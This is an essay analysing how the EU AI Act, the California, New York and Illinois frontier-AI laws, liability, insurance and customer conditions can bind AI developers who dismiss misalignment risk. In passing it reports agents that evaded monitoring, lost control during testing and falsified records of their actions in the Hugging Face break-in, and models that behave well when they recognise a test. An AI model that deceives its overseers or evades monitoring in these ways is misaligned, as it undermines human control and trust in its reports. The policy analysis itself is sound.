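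Many people who are concerned about AI risk also have a stake in the debate, because they work on AI safety and their jobs and funding depend partly on others taking the danger seriously. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a reader argued that if safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history. The reader thought this could bias them, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%. The reader was replying to someone who had suggested that people predicting something unprecedented have to rely more on theory than on past cases. The reader accepted this but objected that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records should count heavily against those who make such arguments.

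The suspicion of bias is fair, but it does not show that the worried researchers are wrong, just as Mistral's commercial interests do not show that Mensch is wrong. More than half of the concerned participants also lowered their estimates in two months, one of them from 60% to 30%, even though their supposed interests would discourage this. Still, a researcher who believes there is a 30% chance of catastrophe has as much reason to think the work important as one who believes the chance is 60%, so lowering the estimate may not have gone much against their interests.

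## Rules that bind developers whatever they believe

Evidence has rarely moved the leading skeptics, but a law can make a developer take precautions without persuading it of anything. A driver who thinks crashes only happen to other people still has to wear a seat belt. How well this works for AI depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Who names the risks that a developer must address?
2. Who measures them?
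3. Who decides on release?
4. Who pays for failure?

A rule still depends on the developer's beliefs if it lets the developer decide which risks to list, how to test for them or which results are acceptable. A company that thinks loss of control is impossible will leave it off the list, test for it carelessly or accept a bad result. Having to pay for failures gives a developer a reason to prevent the failures it expects, but not others.

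Aircraft makers, which LeCun holds up as a model for AI, answer few of these questions themselves. A regulator writes the safety standards for an airliner and must approve the design before it carries passengers. But even strict licensing can fail if the company checks its own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration left much of the safety review of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff, who underestimated the danger of a new flight-control system. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

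### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than any of the American state laws. It presumes a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but for models already on the market, developers have until August 2027 to comply. From August 2, 2026, the act's timetable let the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

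The act gives little guidance on how to test a model. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while other developers must show this another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A signatory must therefore examine misalignment even if its chief executive finds it far-fetched, which makes this requirement the Code's best protection against developers dismissing the risk.

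The developer does most of the measuring, usually with some help from independent evaluators. It sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, must explain them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and must not go ahead if its model fails them. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

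### What the law requires of Mistral

Mistral signed the Code in 2025, although Arthur Mensch calls extreme risks science fiction. Its newest large model, Large 4, very probably falls under the rules, because the research group Epoch AI estimated that Mistral used about twice the threshold computation for Large 2, which it released in 2024. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model, because the act relaxes its rules for open models only when they pose no systemic risk.

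For a model above the threshold, Mistral has to:

1. notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it
2. write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office
3. examine all four risks and test the model for them
4. decide whether each risk is acceptable under its own criteria, and hold the model back if one is not
5. send the AI Office a report that justifies this decision
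6. report serious incidents, within two to fifteen days depending on the harm

Mensch should find the duty concerning harmful manipulation easy to accept, since it is close to his own worry about AI's influence on how people think and vote. He could ask the Commission to exempt a model, but Mistral would have to show that something specific about the model makes it safe. A general argument that nobody will lose control of AI would not be enough.

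Mistral might meet the minimum requirements by writing a short framework that treats loss of control as unacceptable only if a model can copy itself to other computers and survive there unaided. It would then run a few standard tests, pay an outside group for a brief check, and report that Large 4 is far below the limit. It might publish none of this, because the Code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. So Mistral could obey European law and still have no public framework for the AI Safety Index's reviewers to read.

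Testers who expect to find nothing may also stop early. Suppose a model tries to evade monitoring in one of every 200 test scenarios. A team that runs 20 scenarios has about a 10% chance of seeing this, while a team that runs 500 has a 92% chance. Both can truthfully report that they tested for loss of control. The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods, so the AI Office could reject the 20-scenario test if it has enough experts to recognize that the test is too small.

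Even this minimum would have some value. Mistral would have to write down why it considers loss of control unlikely, which Mensch has hardly done in public, and officials could question its reasons.

The threat of a fine adds less pressure. If Mistral's turnover is below €500 million, its maximum fine is €15 million, which may be less than thorough testing would cost. Having to withdraw a model is a more serious threat to a company that sells access to its models. But withdrawal would come too late for Large 4, since Mistral cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

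### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using the same core template. The laws cover "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

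| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
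| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

All three states define catastrophic risk to include the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user and, in a single incident, contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it deals with such risks, including those from models it uses only internally.

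The developer still decides what counts as dangerous. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the developer's framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and nobody else has to approve them. The developer can release a model without a passing test result, as long as it has a current disclosure statement on file with the state that gives details such as its owners and contacts.

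New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which banned large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A company's belief that its model was harmless would not have determined whether the release was legal. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what was unreasonable.

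That was a fair criticism of a vague standard, but the legislature removed the ban instead of defining it better. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the original law in December 2025 only after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the changes also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. California had narrowed its own bill in much the same way before passing it, with a lower maximum penalty and lighter duties for developers with less than $500 million in revenue, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

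### How the state laws treat sincere belief

These laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Mensch could meet the first condition by being sincere, but a developer that denied the risk would also need decent grounds for the denial to meet the second.

The state laws can bind worried developers more tightly than dismissive ones. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so promising more puts it at greater risk of a fine. Suppose a worried company promises to stop using any model that evades monitoring, while a dismissive one promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both find that their models evade monitoring and keep using them, only the worried company has clearly broken the law.

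New York and Illinois also let developers weaken the promises in their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The companies that dropped their voluntary pledges to pause could do the same with promises in a legally required framework.

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets only the attorney general sue for a penalty under the law, so a watchdog can do little beyond making the accusation.

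### Which incidents a developer must report

The definition of a critical incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in doing so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the rules leave to the developer's judgment. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the rule on loss of control would not apply. But some agents falsified records of their actions, in a test OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. Whether OpenAI would have to report the incident then depends on whether the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The developer judges that first, and a company that thinks catastrophe is impossible will hardly ever conclude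 that something has made it more likely.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could expose problems before a model's release, which is when OpenAI's most serious incidents occurred. A developer that dismisses misalignment risk may have few assessments to summarize, but its framework must at least describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use.

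### What Illinois's auditors will check

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, no other state requires this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

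The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and has sound internal controls, not whether its models are safe. If Mistral's hypothetical framework allowed everything short of a model surviving on its own outside the company, an auditor could confirm that Mistral had followed it fully. The audit would still reveal if a developer never ran the tests described in its framework, and careless developers who dismiss misalignment risk are perhaps the most likely to skip them.

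The table compares the laws on the first three questions.

| Rule | Who names the risk | Who measures it | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | The Code | The developer, usually with independent evaluators; the Commission can run its own tests | The developer, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |
| California and New York | The state | The developer | The developer |
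| Illinois | The state | The developer, while auditors check its procedures | The developer |

New York could still take over more of these decisions, because its law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). All the state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

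Fines under these laws punish developers for breaking rules. They don't compensate victims, who have to sue under ordinary liability law. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

### Why liability works only in part

In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonable company would have done. A developer that honestly thought its model harmless can still lose if a reasonable company would have tested it. But the court applies this standard only after harm has occurred. Until then, the developer weighs the possible damages using its own estimate of the risk.

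The table shows what happens in the earlier spending example when the damages a developer expects to pay rise from $10 billion to $100 billion.

| Developer's estimate of the risk | Spending if it expects to pay $10bn | Spending if it expects to pay $100bn |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $46m | $69m |
| 1% | $23m | $46m |
| 0.1% | $0 | $23m |
| 0.01% | $0 | $0 |

With larger damages, a developer that considers misalignment practically impossible (third row) spends about $23 million, which cuts the true risk from 10% to 1%. But no amount of damages affects a developer that puts the risk at exactly zero.

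Companies also can't pay more than they have. If a developer is worth $13 billion, roughly Mistral's valuation in June 2026, a $100 billion judgment costs its owners no more than $13 billion. If it puts the risk at 0.1%, its best safety budget is $2.6 million. No one could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed partly correcting this by awarding extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a company took a much larger risk. Developers would then pay for some of the danger of a catastrophe while they still exist. Courts would have to estimate that danger themselves, so a jury might have to decide a question on which experts disagree.

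The EU is making some of these cases easier to bring. From December 9, 2026, member countries must apply a revised directive that treats software as a product. Victims will have to prove that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that the company was negligent. The outcome therefore won't depend on whether the developer's beliefs were reasonable, though the directive doesn't change the developer's estimate of the risk beforehand.

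### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them without proper oversight in an environment with known kinds of weakness. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

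According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about activities that endanger a community. The state asks for $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each proven violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be just $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. More importantly, Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations.

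A court order could settle some of the four questions for OpenAI by specifying the safeguards it must have before a test. A dismissive developer would be harder to sue for deception, because part of the case against OpenAI is that it promised strict monitoring and did not deliver it. A company that openly promised nothing would have misled fewer people. The nuisance claim would still work against that company, because it depends on the danger rather than the company's promises.

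OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said "We take misalignment seriously" and pointed to the detailed reports that OpenAI has published. If lawsuits use such reports as evidence, developers may look for fewer faults or keep quiet about those they find. In this case, though, the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from investigators.

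Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users tests liability more directly. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that two of the ten counts are for negligence and two for product liability. The suit also names Sam Altman personally. If leaders could lose their own money, the loss they face (L) would rise even when the company was too poor to pay, but the probability they assign to harm (p) would still depend on their own beliefs.

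### Insurance

Mandatory insurance can make a developer's costs depend on the insurer's estimate of misalignment risk instead of its own. Suppose the law required every developer to carry $10 billion of insurance, and an insurer put the risk at 1% without safety work. If the insurer charged only what it expected to pay out, a developer that did no safety work would pay $100 million. If spending $23 million on safety lowered the insurer's estimate to 0.1%, the premium would fall to $10 million and the developer would pay $33 million in total. Even a developer certain that misalignment was impossible would then do the safety work to save money.

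This depends on the insurance being compulsory, because a developer that saw no risk would otherwise go without it. The insurer also has to tell real safety work from paperwork and have enough money to pay the claim. Competition between insurers is another danger, because an insurer that dismisses misalignment will offer the lowest price and careless developers will choose it.

Insurance for ordinary AI failures already exists. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses when an AI tool performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. This is close to the arrangement in the example, but for much smaller losses. But in late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

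No insurer is known to offer developers loss-of-control cover as large as in the example, and none of the three state laws requires such cover. Anthropic itself has warned that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, which suggests that governments would have to insure the largest losses. Governments would then need to charge careless developers more, or the public would pay for risks that the developers had underestimated.

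### Conditions set by suppliers, customers and tools

Private companies such as cloud providers could impose some rules without waiting for a legislature. Cloud providers know when a customer rents enough computers to train a very large model, and they could require a safety framework and outside tests before training starts. Their standard terms ban illegal and harmful uses, but none is known to require tests for misalignment. They have little incentive to start, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn money from the developers they would have to turn away and have invested in several of them. A rejected developer could go to a competitor, and the rules wouldn't reach a developer that trains in its own data centers.

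Customers have more reason to be strict about faults that could hurt them. A hospital buying a robot from AMI Labs could insist on seeing its guardrail tests, and a bank using Mistral's agents could require independent checks that the agents stay within their permissions. Mensch would have to meet such conditions to win the contract, whatever he thinks about extinction. Such conditions don't bind a company like Recursive, which has no widely used product, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model without a contract.

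Common software tools could also influence developers. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a program for testing models, and Anthropic has published Petri, which uses AI agents to look for misaligned behavior. Anyone can choose to use them. The makers of popular training software could have it run such tests automatically on each new version of a model unless the developer switched them off.

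Dismissive developers usually object only to the cost of safety tests, so many would probably leave the tests on. In the spending example, if shared tools cut k (the cost of reducing the risk) to $100,000, a developer that puts the risk at 0.1% would spend about $460,000 instead of nothing. The true risk would then fall from 10% to 0.1%. Tools are unlikely to work that well for the hardest faults. Large developers also write much of their own training software, and warnings help only if someone reads them and acts on them.

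### Objections to mandatory rules

A government doesn't have to be sure that the danger is real to justify safety rules. If the danger is imaginary, as the skeptics' most basic objection holds, the money is wasted. But suppose a law makes a developer spend $20 million to reduce the risk of a $10 billion loss. In the spending example, this removes about 86% of the risk, so the rule pays for itself if the risk without it is above 0.23%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should oppose the rule, unless cheaper safety methods could give the same protection for less than about $8.6 million.

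Critics also expect rules to produce paperwork instead of safety. The Future of Life Institute found some evidence for this. The fuller frameworks that companies wrote before the legal deadlines sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Regulators could reduce the problem by choosing some of the tests themselves and not announcing them in advance, because it is harder to prepare a model for a test the company has never seen than to prepare the right documents for an audit.

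Unreliable tests are a more serious obstacle. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it flags about 14, of which only four are dangerous, and it misses one dangerous model. A law that banned every flagged model would mostly block safe ones. It would make more sense for the law to require closer investigation of flagged models and, for all models, precautions that don't depend on the test, such as isolated research computers and a quick way to stop a model. These help even when a model recognizes the test and behaves well during it.

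Mensch's objection that rules entrench the richest companies is harder to answer, because exempting small companies can also exempt developers of very large models. The American laws apply most duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. xAI can't use this exemption if SpaceX's revenue counts with its own, but Recursive, founded in December 2025, almost certainly can. Recursive could train a model far above the computing threshold and still not have to write a framework. The laws also require a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a company that kept its self-improving system to itself would not have to write one, though it would still have to report critical incidents.

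In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature finds that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the leaders, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A rule based on computing power alone, like the EU's, covers a well-funded startup even if it has no revenue. Governments could pay for poorer companies' tests, which would protect competition without exempting any company from the rules.

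The state laws apply to foreign developers if people can use their models in the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that this covers practically every major frontier developer. The same analysis cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. A regulator can fine a foreign company that has customers or offices in its territory, but has little power over one with neither. China's binding rules do not yet require tests for misalignment.

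Rules that cover only some builders still reduce the risk, but by less than the share of builders they cover. In the earlier example, there was a 96% chance that at least one of 30 builders dismissed misalignment. If good rules made 25 of them take precautions whatever they believed, there would still be a 41% chance that at least one of the other five was dismissive. Even if the rules covered 29, there would be a 10% chance that the remaining builder was dismissive.
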